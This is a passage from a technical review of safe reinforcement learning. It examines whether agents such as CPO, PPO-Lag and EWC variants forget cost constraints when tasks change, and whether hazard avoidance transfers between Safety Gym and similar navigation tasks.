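Coursey and colleagues give two causes for the violations. They write that the change in dynamics seemed to set them off, and also that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward signal changes. In this benchmark the dynamics and the reward signal change together, along with the object on the table and the place the arm has to reach. The experiment therefore can't separate the two causes, although they would act at different times.

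The agent doesn't observe its reward, so a new reward can change its behaviour only through an update. If the new reward causes the cost to rise, the cost should stay low until at least the first update, which comes after about 40 episodes with SafePO's default settings. A new layout would affect behaviour from the first episode. The observation has 53 numbers: 25 for the current positions of the gripper and objects, 25 for the previous ones and three for the goal. None of them labels the task. When the button replaces the faucet, the same inputs take unfamiliar values, and the policy may send the arm along a path it never practised. Coursey and colleagues argue that cost can rise even when the states relevant to safety stay the same. Here, the arm's position relative to the mug may change even though the mug does not.

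Renewed exploration, like the effect of the reward, would come later. CPO has no rule that makes its actions more random when the task changes, but once the old movements stop earning reward, its updates favour different ones, some of which pass close to the mug. Meanwhile, the network that predicts future cost still reflects the faucet task. CPO uses that network's predictions to check whether an update is safe, so it could accept one that raises the cost.

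In OmniSafe (2023), another library of constrained algorithms, CPO checks before each update whether the average episode cost is over the limit. If it is, the update is meant to bring the policy back within the limit. If one permitted step can't do that, the update leaves out reward and only reduces cost. The size limit on each step still applies, so recovery from a large violation can take many updates. This procedure should produce a burst of cost followed by a gradual return to the limit whenever CPO enters a situation for which its policy is unsafe, whether or not it has been there before.

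CPO also exceeds its limits when the task stays the same, and according to SafePO it does so more often than Lagrangian methods in ordinary benchmark runs. A useful control for the spikes would be to make the same plot around arbitrary points mid-task. If jumps of similar size appeared there, the task change would have little to do with the spikes.

### A limit of 25 degrees, or of 0.05

The three constrained algorithms all had a cost limit of 25, carried over from the running robots. Coursey and colleagues justify it for the mug by saying that some tilting is acceptable and "25 degrees should be fine". That figure describes the mug's tilt at one moment, but the algorithms normally compare the limit with the cost of a whole episode. OmniSafe's CPO code does so explicitly, and according to SafePO's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, the penalty weight is updated each epoch from the total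 cost violation of current episodes.

If the limit went into the algorithms unchanged, the permitted average tilt over a 500-step episode was

$$\frac{25}{500} = 0.05 \text{ degrees}.$$

A mug that rocks by 5 degrees for five steps reaches the limit. Averaged over an epoch of 40 episodes, the limit allows one mug to lie flat for 11 steps in total. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would correspond to a constant tilt of only about a quarter of a degree. To allow 25 degrees at every step, the undiscounted limit would have to be 12,500.

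The paper doesn't mention any rescaling, and the results suggest that there was none that large. Even PPO on the faucet averaged only about 2,900 per episode, far below 12,500. With a limit that loose, PPO-Lag's penalty would mostly have stayed near zero, and PPO-Lag should have succeeded about as often as PPO, but its success rate was 12%. Network size is unlikely to explain the failure, since PPO with EWC used the same 128 neurons and succeeded 88% of the time.

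The very strict limit doesn't explain everything, because CPO had the same one and succeeded 85% of the time. The difference may lie in what each algorithm carries over from earlier violations. CPPO-PID keeps a running sum of how far each epoch's average cost is above or below the limit. If a mug falls early in one episode and lies there for 444 steps, while the other 39 episodes of the epoch have no cost, the average cost is about 1,000, which adds 975 to the sum. An epoch with no cost subtracts only 25, so it would take 39 of them, more than a third of a visit, to offset that one accident, unless the code caps the sum. PPO-Lag also keeps its penalty weight from one epoch to the next, although SafePO uses an optimiser that smooths the changes. CPO stores no penalty, so it can return to increasing reward once recent episodes are within the limit.

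This explanation is untested, and Safe EWC's results complicate it. Safe EWC has no cost limit but subtracts five points of reward for every degree of tilt, and it succeeded only 14% of the time. A large tilt penalty can evidently stop an arm from learning these tasks even without a limit, so a strict limit may have driven the penalty too high in PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID.

The way the settings were chosen may have made the problem worse. For the constrained algorithms, Coursey and colleagues chose the settings with the highest final reward after subtracting a penalty for final cost, measured over five episodes of the faucet task. A mug lying flat for one whole episode would add 9,000 to the five-episode average cost, so the search could easily have selected settings that produce an arm that stays away from the mug and leaves the faucet running.

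Whatever the cause, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID learned too little here for their forgetting scores to be informative. CPPO-PID's success rates were 0.00, 0.03 and 0.00, so the range used to normalise its score was close to zero. With a range of about 0.01, an agent whose success rate rose from 0.010 to 0.016 between visits would score about −0.6. The changes behind the paper's figure of −0.618 averaged at most one percentage point on any task, although the figure suggests a large improvement when the agent returned to a task. In a sample of 20 episodes, a single lucky success changes the rate by five percentage points.

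Coursey and colleagues report that the other constrained methods had lower success rates but did not forget safety as drastically as CPO. Like the slow runners, these arms may have had few chances to violate the constraint. PPO-Lag's results are consistent with this explanation. It succeeded more than occasionally only on the button task, at 28%, and its total cost there was four times that on the faucet task and eight times that on the drawer task. Rerunning PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID with a looser limit, so that both learn the tasks before the sequence repeats, would show whether their costs also spike when the tasks return.

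## Does protecting earlier learning also protect the constraint?

Unlike CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, continual learning methods have a mechanism for preserving what an agent learned on earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues added two of them to PPO: elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and experience replay. Neither accounts for cost, so they also designed two versions of EWC that do. One of these, Safe EWC, had the lowest total cost of any method on both running robots. It is unclear whether this was because the agent retained what it had learned about the constraint or because it was penalized more heavily for violating it.

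### How EWC protects old weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC. They reasoned that a large network can solve a task with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good solution to a new task close to the solution for the old one. When training on task A ends, the algorithm saves the value $w_i^{\text{old}}$ of each weight and estimates its importance $F_i$. During training on task B, it minimises

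$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\bigl(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty weight in PPO-Lag) sets how much the old task counts. The added term pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a stronger pull on important weights. A third task adds a second term of the same kind.

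The importance comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a policy, the algorithm takes $N$ states and actions recorded on the old task, works out how fast the log-probability of each action changes with the weight, and averages the squares:

$$g_{n,i} = \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial w_i}, \qquad F_i \approx \frac{g_{1,i}^2 + \dots + g_{N,i}^2}{N}.$$

A weight has high importance if a small change in it would greatly alter the probability of the actions the agent took. With the $\lambda$ of 12.9 used on the HalfCheetah, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.1 would add 0.26 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 0.01 by the same amount would add only 0.0006.

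The formula for $F_i$ includes neither reward nor cost, so EWC protects whatever the agent was doing when training on the task ended, including any unsafe behavior.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sequences of ten Atari games and periodically measured the score on all ten with learning switched off. Each game added at most 1 point to the total, for human-level play. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, whereas agents with EWC learned to play several games. Those agents also had a few parameters reserved for each game, and EWC protected a game only after 20 million frames of experience with it.

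Coursey and colleagues used a simpler version, which starts protecting the policy network at the end of the first task. On the Ant, this meant protecting a policy that could barely walk. In 2025 they estimated importance from the last 20 episodes of a task, but in 2026 they used only the last episode. For the robot arm, the mug has only one starting position in a single episode.

### Adding EWC to PPO

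The 2026 paper includes an ablation that adds components to plain PPO to see what each contributes. In the table, CF-EWC stands for Cost-Fisher EWC, which gives less protection to behaviour that incurred cost. Safe EWC instead subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Total costs are means with standard deviations over tasks and seeds.

| Benchmark | Method | Final reward or success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
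|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,078.8 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO+EWC | 2,036.6 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| HalfCheetah | CF-EWC | 2,067.1 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282.1 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| Ant | PPO+EWC | 3,645.3 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| Ant | CF-EWC | 3,739.7 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |
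| Ant | Safe EWC | 2,689.9 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
| Mug | PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| Mug | PPO+EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Mug | CF-EWC | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |
| Mug | Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

Adding EWC to PPO lowered total cost by 13% on the HalfCheetah but raised it by 20% on the Ant and 16% on the mug tasks. All three changes are smaller than the standard deviations. The Ant also earned more reward with EWC, so it was probably moving faster, which would raise its cost anyway. A single run produced at least 97% of PPO+EWC's total cost on the button task, according to the formula applied earlier to CPO. The arm's success rate on that task was 100% in every run, so it can master the task and still incur a high cost.

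EWC did little for reward either. On the HalfCheetah, average forgetting was 0.242 both with and without it. EWC reduced the reward lost on the body without a back leg from 1,124 points to 903, but the losses on the other two bodies grew. PPO+EWC also used smaller training batches, a network twice as large on the Ant and one four times as large for the arm, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of EWC. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on a shorter sequence of two HalfCheetah bodies and found less forgetting with EWC than without it at every value they tried, though higher values did not reliably help more.

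Even if EWC had preserved these policies perfectly, it could not have kept the agents within the speed limit, because PPO+EWC learns from reward alone and is never trained to obey the limit. In the 2025 results, it lost 26% of its reward on returning to the intact HalfCheetah, compared with 47% for CPO, so by that measure it forgot less. Its total cost on that body was 25,044. If the totals are sums over epochs, as seems likely, that is about 500 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, which means EWC was protecting the weights of an agent that broke the limit about half the time. This is a serious safety failure, but not constraint forgetting, because the agent had never learned the constraint.

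These results therefore don't show what EWC would do for an agent trained with CPO or PPO-Lag. If such an agent met its limit at the end of a task, keeping its behaviour nearly the same should also keep its cost nearly the same. But EWC penalises a change in weights equally in either direction, whether it makes the robot slower or faster. Constrained agents tend to settle just under their limit, so even a small change could take them over it. EWC also estimates the importance of weights only from situations in the recorded episodes. An arm that has learned to stay clear of the mug will rarely come close to tipping it, so EWC may give little protection to the weights that matter in a near miss. In the grid-world experiments of *SafeAdapt* (2026), EWC does start from a policy that has had safety training.

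### Giving unsafe behaviour less protection

CF-EWC divides each sample's contribution to the importance estimate by one plus its cost $c_n$:

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{g_{1,i}^2}{1+c_1} + \dots + \frac{g_{N,i}^2}{1+c_N}\right).$$

The aim is to keep safe behaviour while letting later training overwrite unsafe behaviour, but total cost stayed within about 3% of PPO+EWC's on every benchmark.

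The formula makes little difference on the running robots. The cost of a step is either 0 or 1, so a step above the speed limit still counts half as much as a safe one. Even if an agent broke the limit at every step, CF-EWC would be the same as ordinary EWC with half the $\lambda$.

For the arm, the reweighting can be much stronger, because a mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so its sample counts only 1/91 as much. Cost still hardly fell, and forgetting rose from 0.366 to 0.510. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget unsafe behaviour isn't enough to prevent violations. This makes sense, since CF-EWC still trains on the ordinary reward, and weakening the EWC penalty lets the policy change without steering it towards safer behaviour.

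### Safe EWC and the missing control

Safe EWC does give the agent such a reason, by training it on

$$r_{\text{Safe EWC}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - 5\,C(s,a).$$

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues chose the factor of 5 by dividing the highest reward PPO+EWC achieved by its highest cost, so that the two would matter equally. This penalty is severe for the running robots. A HalfCheetah's reward at each step is roughly equal to its speed, so breaking the limit of 3.2 metres per second would leave it better off after the penalty only if it ran faster than about 8.2. A fully trained PPO agent reaches about 6.4. The Ant would have to exceed 7.6 metres per second, but its top speed is about 5.2. The best policy under this reward therefore never breaks the limit, while CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are allowed to break it 25 times per episode.

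This difference could explain much of Safe EWC's advantage over those algorithms. On the Ant, its total works out to about 6 violations per episode, compared with 16 to 20 for the three constrained algorithms, which were not rewarded for going further below their limit.

PPO+EWC makes a fairer comparison, since it used the same network and training settings as Safe EWC. Changing the reward cut total cost by 94% on the HalfCheetah, 97% on the Ant and 81% on the mug tasks. The penalty clearly works, at least in combination with EWC. To find out whether EWC contributes anything, one would need a fourth kind of agent, which neither paper includes:

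| Total cost (HalfCheetah / Ant / mug) | Ordinary reward | Reward minus 5 × cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without EWC | 7,368 / 9,181 / 112,210 | no results |
| With EWC | 6,423 / 11,062 / 130,253 | 393 / 312 / 25,014 |

A cost penalty can work well without any protection against forgetting. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on visual input, PPO with cost as a negative reward had almost no cost on one task and earned the most reward of the methods that met the safety limit there. In similar tests on simulated robots in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023), larger fixed penalties usually led to fewer violations but lower reward. Neither result involves returning to an earlier task, but both make it plausible that PPO with the penalised reward would have had a low total cost here too.

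There are some signs that Safe EWC remembered the constraint. In the 2025 experiments, its cost on the intact HalfCheetah was higher than CPO's at first but lower by the fourth visit, and Coursey and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered the constraint between visits. But by then it had also trained on that body for three million steps, under a penalty that keeps pushing cost towards zero, which could also explain the drop. The lack of a spike when the arm returned to the button is weaker evidence, because there was no spike on the first visit either, before the arm had any experience of the button.

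In the 2025 results, reward forgetting is also a poor indicator of cost. Forgetting here means the percentage of reward lost by the first episode after the agent returns to an earlier task.

| Robot and body | Forgetting, PPO+EWC | Forgetting, Safe EWC | Total cost, PPO+EWC | Total cost, Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, intact | 26.1% | 19.6% | 25,044 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah, no front | 30.8% | 36.2% | 707 | 17 |
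| HalfCheetah, no back | 71.8% | 62.3% | 1,074 | 396 |
| Ant, intact | −402.2% | −507.2% | 11,543 | 323 |
| Ant, no front | 21.2% | 31.9% | 6,847 | 305 |
| Ant, no back | −7.0% | −16.7% | 2,551 | 218 |

The negative figures for the Ant again reflect that training on one body helped with another. Safe EWC's total cost was 63% to 98% lower in every row, but it forgot more reward than PPO+EWC on both robots when the front was missing. In 2026, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID also forgot less reward on the Ant than Safe EWC, although neither uses EWC.

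The missing experiment would train PPO on the penalised reward, with Safe EWC's settings but without EWC, and record both agents' costs when they return to each task. If the costs were the same, the penalty alone would explain Safe EWC's results. If the two agents had similar costs at the end of the previous visit but the agent without EWC had a higher cost on return, the results would be partly due to EWC.

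Safe EWC kept costs low on the mug tasks, but its success rates were only 39% on the button, 3% on the faucet and 0% on the drawer. Its penalty factor of 5 suited a cost of at most 1 per step, but a mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so the arm loses 450 points of reward at every step. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes how a large fixed penalty can make an agent focus only on the constraint early in training and then get stuck with a poor policy. Ray and colleagues warned that the right penalty size is also hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained an ant-like robot that was rewarded for running in a circle but had to stay inside a smaller area. It ran up huge costs with a penalty factor of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a factor of 5.

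### Moving the penalty into the loss

Coursey and colleagues also tested a version that left the reward unchanged and added five times the cost directly to the training loss. On HalfCheetah, this version had a final reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, forgetting of 0.242 and a total cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4. All five numbers are identical to those for PPO+EWC, which has no cost penalty.

Coursey and colleagues suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the rest of the loss. But even a weak term would have changed the weights slightly. Such small differences grow over eight million steps, so at least one digit in the results would almost certainly have changed.

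A likelier explanation, though still an inference, is that the term had no effect on training. The network learns by following the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed. The cost of an episode that has already happened is a fixed number. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a tutorial on policy optimisation, makes the same point about reward: the environment doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the total reward of a given run has a gradient of zero. If $\bar{C}$ is the average recorded cost, then

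$$\nabla_w\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} + 5\,\bar{C}\right) = \nabla_w\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}\right).$$

With the same random seeds, the two versions would then make identical updates and produce identical results. A copying error in the table would also explain the match.

Expected cost does depend on the weights, because they determine which actions the agent is likely to take. To reduce it, an algorithm has to make actions less likely when high costs follow them. PPO already makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that follows, so subtracting cost from the reward has this effect. PPO-Lag achieves the same effect with a separate estimate for cost. If the cost term in the loss had no gradient, the experiment can't show whether a cost penalty works better in the reward or in the loss.

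### Experience replay

Experience replay protects old learning by training on stored data from earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues stored the last five million steps and drew half of each PPO training batch from them. On the HalfCheetah, this gave the lowest normalised forgetting of any method, 0.173. The total cost was 667, less than a tenth of plain PPO's.

Both figures look better than they are. The final reward was only 505, about a quarter of PPO's, so the agents had little skill to lose. They also moved slowly. Even on the intact body, a reward of 883 implies an average speed of at most 1.5 metres per second, less than half the limit. One of the five runs produced at least 88% of the cost on that body, so perhaps only one agent learned to move fast enough to break the limit often. Training on old data may have slowed PPO's learning so much because PPO works best with data its current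 policy has just collected.

The program ran out of memory when using replay on the Ant and mug tasks, so there are no replay results for them. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to the larger observations and treat it as a practical limitation of replay. But five million Ant observations of 105 numbers each take up about 2 gigabytes in single precision, and their computer had 256 gigabytes of memory. The failures may have more to do with how the program stored the data, or how many runs shared the machine, than with replay itself.

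The replay agents, like the PPO+EWC agents, trained on reward alone, so they had not learned a constraint that replay could preserve. Replay could be more useful with a constrained algorithm such as CPO or PPO-Lag, because stored data could provide some of the missing information about cost on old tasks. Coursey and colleagues suggest using replay to rehearse safety-critical situations but have not tested this.

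## Hazard avoidance carried into new navigation tasks

Several research groups have trained an agent to avoid hazards in one navigation task and then moved it to another. The earlier training usually helped, but the agents still entered hazards, sometimes many times in a short period. These experiments measured constraint violations only on the new task, so they are better evidence of how well avoidance transfers than of how much an agent later forgets.

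### Safety Gym

Most of the experiments use Safety Gym, the simulator Ray and colleagues built for their 2019 benchmark, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. A small robot moves around a flat area, using simulated lidar to detect how close various objects are in each direction. In goal tasks it has to reach a marked spot, which then moves elsewhere. In button tasks it has to press the correct button out of several, and in push tasks it has to push a box to a goal.

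Hazard zones are circles on the floor. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a common cost limit is 25, as in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some tasks have further costs, such as those *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists for displacing objects and leaving a safe region. Names such as PointGoal1 combine the robot, the task and the difficulty level.

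The robot earns reward for getting closer to its target and loses reward for moving away. As with the mug, losing skill can raise cost here instead of lowering it.

### Avoidance that was lost and avoidance that never applied

An agent may enter hazards early in a new task because training on that task has damaged the avoidance it had learned, or because that avoidance never covered the new layout. For example, a robot that has learned to steer around hazards in a fixed grid may fail to avoid them when they are scattered at random, even if it still handles the grid perfectly. The robot arm's first onset spike on the button task could also have either cause.

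Let $\pi_1$ be the policy at the end of the first task, and let both tasks have a cost limit of $d$. The agent's avoidance never covered the second task if

$$J_C^{(1)}(\pi_1) \le d \ \text{ but } \ J_C^{(2)}(\pi_1) > d.$$

An experimenter can check whether hazard avoidance carries over to a new task by running the old policy on that task before any update. Constraint forgetting is the loss of avoidance the agent had already learned, and experimenters can measure it only by testing the agent on the first task again. The same agent can fail to carry avoidance over to the new task and also forget it on the first.

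A plot of cost on the new task gives only partial evidence of forgetting. As with the arm, cost incurred before the first update can't be due to forgetting. If cost starts low and rises after some updates, the agent may be forgetting to avoid hazards, or it may have learned where the new target is and started driving through places it didn't reach before.

### A robot with a guard

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, noted that an agent might forget how to avoid hazards while retraining on a new task. The first stage of training used a goal task with 24 hazards in a fixed grid. The new task was either a button task with eight randomly placed hazards or a push task in which the robot had to cross a grid of 20 hazards to reach the box.

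They compared three agents on the new tasks. One started from random weights. Another had already trained on the goal task with its hazards. The third also started with a random policy, but it had a guard, a separate network that had learned to avoid hazards in the goal task and whose weights stayed fixed from then on. The guard receives the same observations as the policy, plus the action the policy proposes. It outputs an action of its own and a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and the robot carries out the mixture

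$$a = m\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{guard}}.$$

With $m$ near 1 the policy is in control, and with $m$ near 0 the guard takes over. During its own training, the guard received the reward

$$r_{\text{guard}} = (1 - 100\,h)\,m\,r\,\times 15,$$

where $r$ is progress towards the goal and $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The guard does best by leaving the policy alone unless a hazard is near. The formula has a flaw, though. If the robot is inside a hazard and moving away from the goal, both $1-100h$ and $r$ are negative, so the guard earns a large positive reward. This should be uncommon, because the policy it trained with was good at approaching the goal, but it may be one reason the guard was imperfect.

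None of the three agents had a cost limit. Instead, Grbic and Risi subtracted 1 point from the reward for every step in a hazard on the button task, and 10 points on the push task. Their results therefore show how often the robots entered hazards, but not whether the robots satisfied a constraint.

Over ten runs on the button task, the agent with earlier training had far fewer collisions than the one starting from scratch, and the guarded agent had fewer still, with a median of 608. (A "collision" here is a step inside a hazard zone.) Training lasted 300 epochs of about 215 episodes each. If the 608 covers all of them, the guarded robot spent one step in a hazard per hundred or so episodes:

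$$\frac{608}{300 \times 215} \approx 0.009.$$

Grbic and Risi plotted the other two agents' collisions without giving numbers. For comparison, they cited Ray and colleagues' results on the standard button task, where unconstrained agents averaged about 200 collisions per episode and constrained ones about 25. Grbic and Risi changed the task, so these figures are only a rough guide. The guarded robot moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward.

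Earlier training protected the agent less reliably on the push task. The agent starting from scratch had a large spike in collisions at the start, and the agent with earlier training also had large spikes. The guarded agent avoided the hazards almost completely. All three earned similar rewards.

Grbic and Risi report large collision spikes for both unguarded agents at the start of training. Each epoch collected 216,000 steps before the policy changed, so the first point on each collision curve measures the policy the agent had before training on the new task. Any part of a spike within that first epoch therefore can't be due to lost avoidance. The new layout isn't an obvious cause either, since the robot had already trained in a grid of hazards, although it now had to enter the grid from outside and cross it.

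Grbic and Risi attribute the spike to exploration. During training the agent adds random noise to its actions, and in a dense grid a small random movement can put the robot in a hazard. The noise had an initial standard deviation of 0.6, while the intended actions lay between −0.1 and 0.1. If those numbers are on the same scale, the noise was at first much larger than the actions. Training normally reduces the noise, but Grbic and Risi don't state whether the agent kept its reduced noise when it changed tasks or went back to 0.6. If the noise was reset, a spike could occur even if the agent had retained its learned avoidance. Running the policy on the push task without noise, before the first update, would have shown whether the noise caused the spike.

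The comparison doesn't show whether the guarded agent did better because the guard's fixed weights prevented forgetting or because the guard acted without noise and could override the noisy policy.

### Constraints written in English

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Hazard World, a grid world in which the agent collects objects while obeying a written rule, such as walking on water no more than five times. The grid contains lava, water and grass, and the layout changes every episode. A separately trained network predicts from the text which squares are dangerous and how many visits the rule allows. The policy then trains with PCPO, a method related to CPO. Each update first changes the policy to increase reward, then moves it to the nearest policy predicted to satisfy the limit.

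Agents were also trained on the rules about lava and tested in Lavawall, a map where lava is the only hazard. The table gives average cost minus the limit, so a negative number means the agent complied. The reward-only agent has the same policy network but ignores the constraint.

| Agent | Hazard World, limit 0 | Lavawall, limit 0 | Hazard World, limit 4 | Lavawall, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
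| Random movement | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| Reward only | 8.0 | 54.7 | 2.4 | 50.7 |
| Constrained | 1.9 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 1.8 |

With a limit of 4, the constrained agent's average cost was 2.9 in Hazard World, within the limit, and 5.8 in Lavawall, above it. Its hazard avoidance didn't fully carry over to the new map. This can't be forgetting, because the agent had not trained in Lavawall. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the agents in the two settings had trained on different sets of rules.

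How well the avoidance transferred depends on the comparison. With a limit of 0, the cost of random movement rose by about a third in Lavawall, while the constrained agent's cost rose by about half, so the agent lost some of its advantage over random movement. But it did well compared with the reward-only agent, whose cost rose almost sevenfold. That increase suggests that lava is much harder to avoid in Lavawall on the way to a reward.

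In a 2021 revision, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned trained policies on new rewards without giving them the cost signal. They present the violations in bar charts, and the only summary figure they give is 1.8 times fewer violations than existing approaches. This figure compares different methods, not one policy before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure forgetting.

Withdrawing the cost signal is still a useful idea, because in most transfer experiments the agent keeps receiving costs and can relearn avoidance as fast as it loses it. Without the signal, no update penalizes entering a hazard, so if violations stay low, the avoidance must come from earlier training. Frequent violations are harder to interpret, because the agent may have forgotten the hazard or may have learned from the new reward to take a short cut across the lava, which training no longer penalizes.

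### From buttons to goals with CPO

In the navigation experiment closest to the CMDP setting, Mani, Mai and colleagues (*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, 2025) trained CPO on PointButton1 and transferred the policy to PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 10 on each. PointButton1 penalises pressing the wrong button and hitting moving objects as well as entering hazard zones, so the agent moved to a task with fewer kinds of danger. To make the two tasks' inputs match, they merged the lidar readings into one set that gives the distance and type of the nearest object.

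Mani and colleagues also tested a version of CPO with an extra network that learns to predict, from each state the robot visits, how many steps will pass before the robot next incurs a cost, up to 80 steps ahead. The policy takes this prediction as part of its input. They transferred the network with or without the policy, and either froze the network or let it continue learning.

Transferring the policy helped plain CPO learn the goal task with less experience than starting from scratch. Adding the frozen danger network sped up learning further. Learning was faster still when the network kept training, and cost also stayed within the limit better. Mani and colleagues report these results only as curves, with no values in the text. They average the main single-task results over five seeds but don't say how many seeds they used for the transfer runs.

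The frozen danger network provides some evidence about the two causes, forgetting and a poor fit between tasks. When the policy started from scratch, a frozen danger network from the button task helped it satisfy the constraint sooner, but a danger network trained from scratch on the goal task led to better performance in the end. Forgetting can't explain this difference, because the frozen network did not change. Mani and colleagues attribute it to the two tasks having their dangerous states in different places.

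Plain CPO may have had little to transfer. In the single-task runs, its final return was 0.91 on PointButton1, compared with 6.25 on PointGoal1. Its cost on PointButton1 averaged 1.64 per hundred steps over all of training, or about 16 per 1,000-step episode, against a limit of 10. That average includes the early, unsafe part of training, so the final policy may have met the limit. But if the transferred policy came from a similar run, it could barely press buttons and may not have been reliably safe.

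### A harder version of the same task

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, moved agents in the other direction, from PointGoal1 to PointGoal2, which has more hazards and more kinds of them. FOSP first trains a policy on recorded data, using a model of the environment that predicts rewards and costs. It then freezes that policy and trains a new one in the live environment. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the agent chooses between them with probability

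$$P(k) \propto \exp\!\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}} - \frac{Q^C_k}{C_{\max}}\right)\right].$$

Here $Q_k$ and $Q^C_k$ are the expected future reward and cost of action $k$, each divided by the largest possible total, and $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. An action with high expected reward and low expected cost is more likely to be chosen.

After a million training steps on recorded PointGoal1 data and half a million live steps on PointGoal2, FOSP performed better and incurred less cost than SafeDreamer, a similar constrained method. Cao and colleagues give this result as a plot. Their table for agents that trained on one task throughout helps to show what to expect from the move. These are average costs per episode over five seeds:

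| Agent | PointGoal1, recorded data only | PointGoal1, after live training | PointGoal2, recorded data only | PointGoal2, after live training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSP | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 0.23 |
| SafeDreamer | 1.5 | 0.02 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| DreamerV3 (no constraint) | 82.3 | 85.1 | 367.1 | 290.2 |

PointGoal2 is much more dangerous than PointGoal1. When trained only on recorded data, the unconstrained agent incurred more than four times as much cost there. FOSP began live training on PointGoal2 at a cost of 7.5 even when its recorded data came from that task. An agent first trained on PointGoal1 would probably start at least that high even if it had kept all of its hazard avoidance, so a higher initial cost on PointGoal2 would not be a sign of forgetting.

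Cao and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to touch a target without hitting obstacles. The training data were 200 recorded movements, covering only three target positions and six obstacle positions. The researchers then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, and ran 20 trials of each new task. Before any fine-tuning, the arm hit an obstacle in 50% of trials on one task and 60% on another. After 40 gradient steps of fine-tuning, both rates were 20%. Forgetting did not cause the initial collisions, because the policy had not yet changed. The changes to the task may not explain all of them either, because an arm trained on so few movements might also hit obstacles in the original task.

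FOSP has two features that could preserve the hazard avoidance learned on the first task. The old policy stays frozen, and new experience is stored with the old recordings, so the agent keeps training on cost data from that task. This is close to the rehearsal that Coursey and colleagues suggested but did not test. It may still not be enough, because the estimates the agent uses to choose between policies keep changing. If the agent returned to PointGoal1, it might rarely choose the old policy, even though that policy was still safe there.

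Returning the agent to PointGoal1 would test that, but Cao and colleagues don't describe doing so. Likewise, Grbic and Risi don't report putting their robot back among the hazards of the goal task, Yang and colleagues don't go back to the original rewards after fine-tuning, and Mani and colleagues don't return to the buttons. All four groups had the first task available in simulation, so the extra measurement would have taken little work. Other experiments do include frozen re-tests of a first task.

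### Newer safeguards for fine-tuning

Some later methods, like Grbic and Risi's guard, use something besides the policy itself to keep the agent safe. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a model of the environment predicts the cost of the next few steps while a robot fine-tunes its policy. If the predicted cost is too high, a separate recovery policy chooses the action.

An experiment in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) shows why such a safeguard may be necessary. A general-purpose robot model learned to play air hockey by imitating an expert. Its constraint violations increased as fine-tuning went on, even though the expert's demonstrations were safe. When a separate safety module corrected its actions, the robot stayed within the constraints throughout. Safe training examples are therefore not enough to keep violations from rising. The rise isn't evidence of constraint forgetting,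 because the experiment doesn't establish that the model obeyed these constraints before fine-tuning.

*SPoRt* (2025) takes a different approach and limits how far fine-tuning can move a policy away from a safe starting point. If the original policy violates the constraint with probability $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ over $T$ steps, the fine-tuned policy's probability is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{task}} = \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}.$$

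In this formula $\alpha$ caps the ratio between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's. The guarantee weakens quickly over long episodes. Guaranteeing that the probability of a violation rises no more than tenfold over the 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode would require an $\alpha$ of about 1.0023, which leaves very little room to learn a new task. But if the cap also held in the states of the first task, and the robot's dynamics had not changed, the same bound would apply when the robot returned there, limiting how much of the constraint it could forget.

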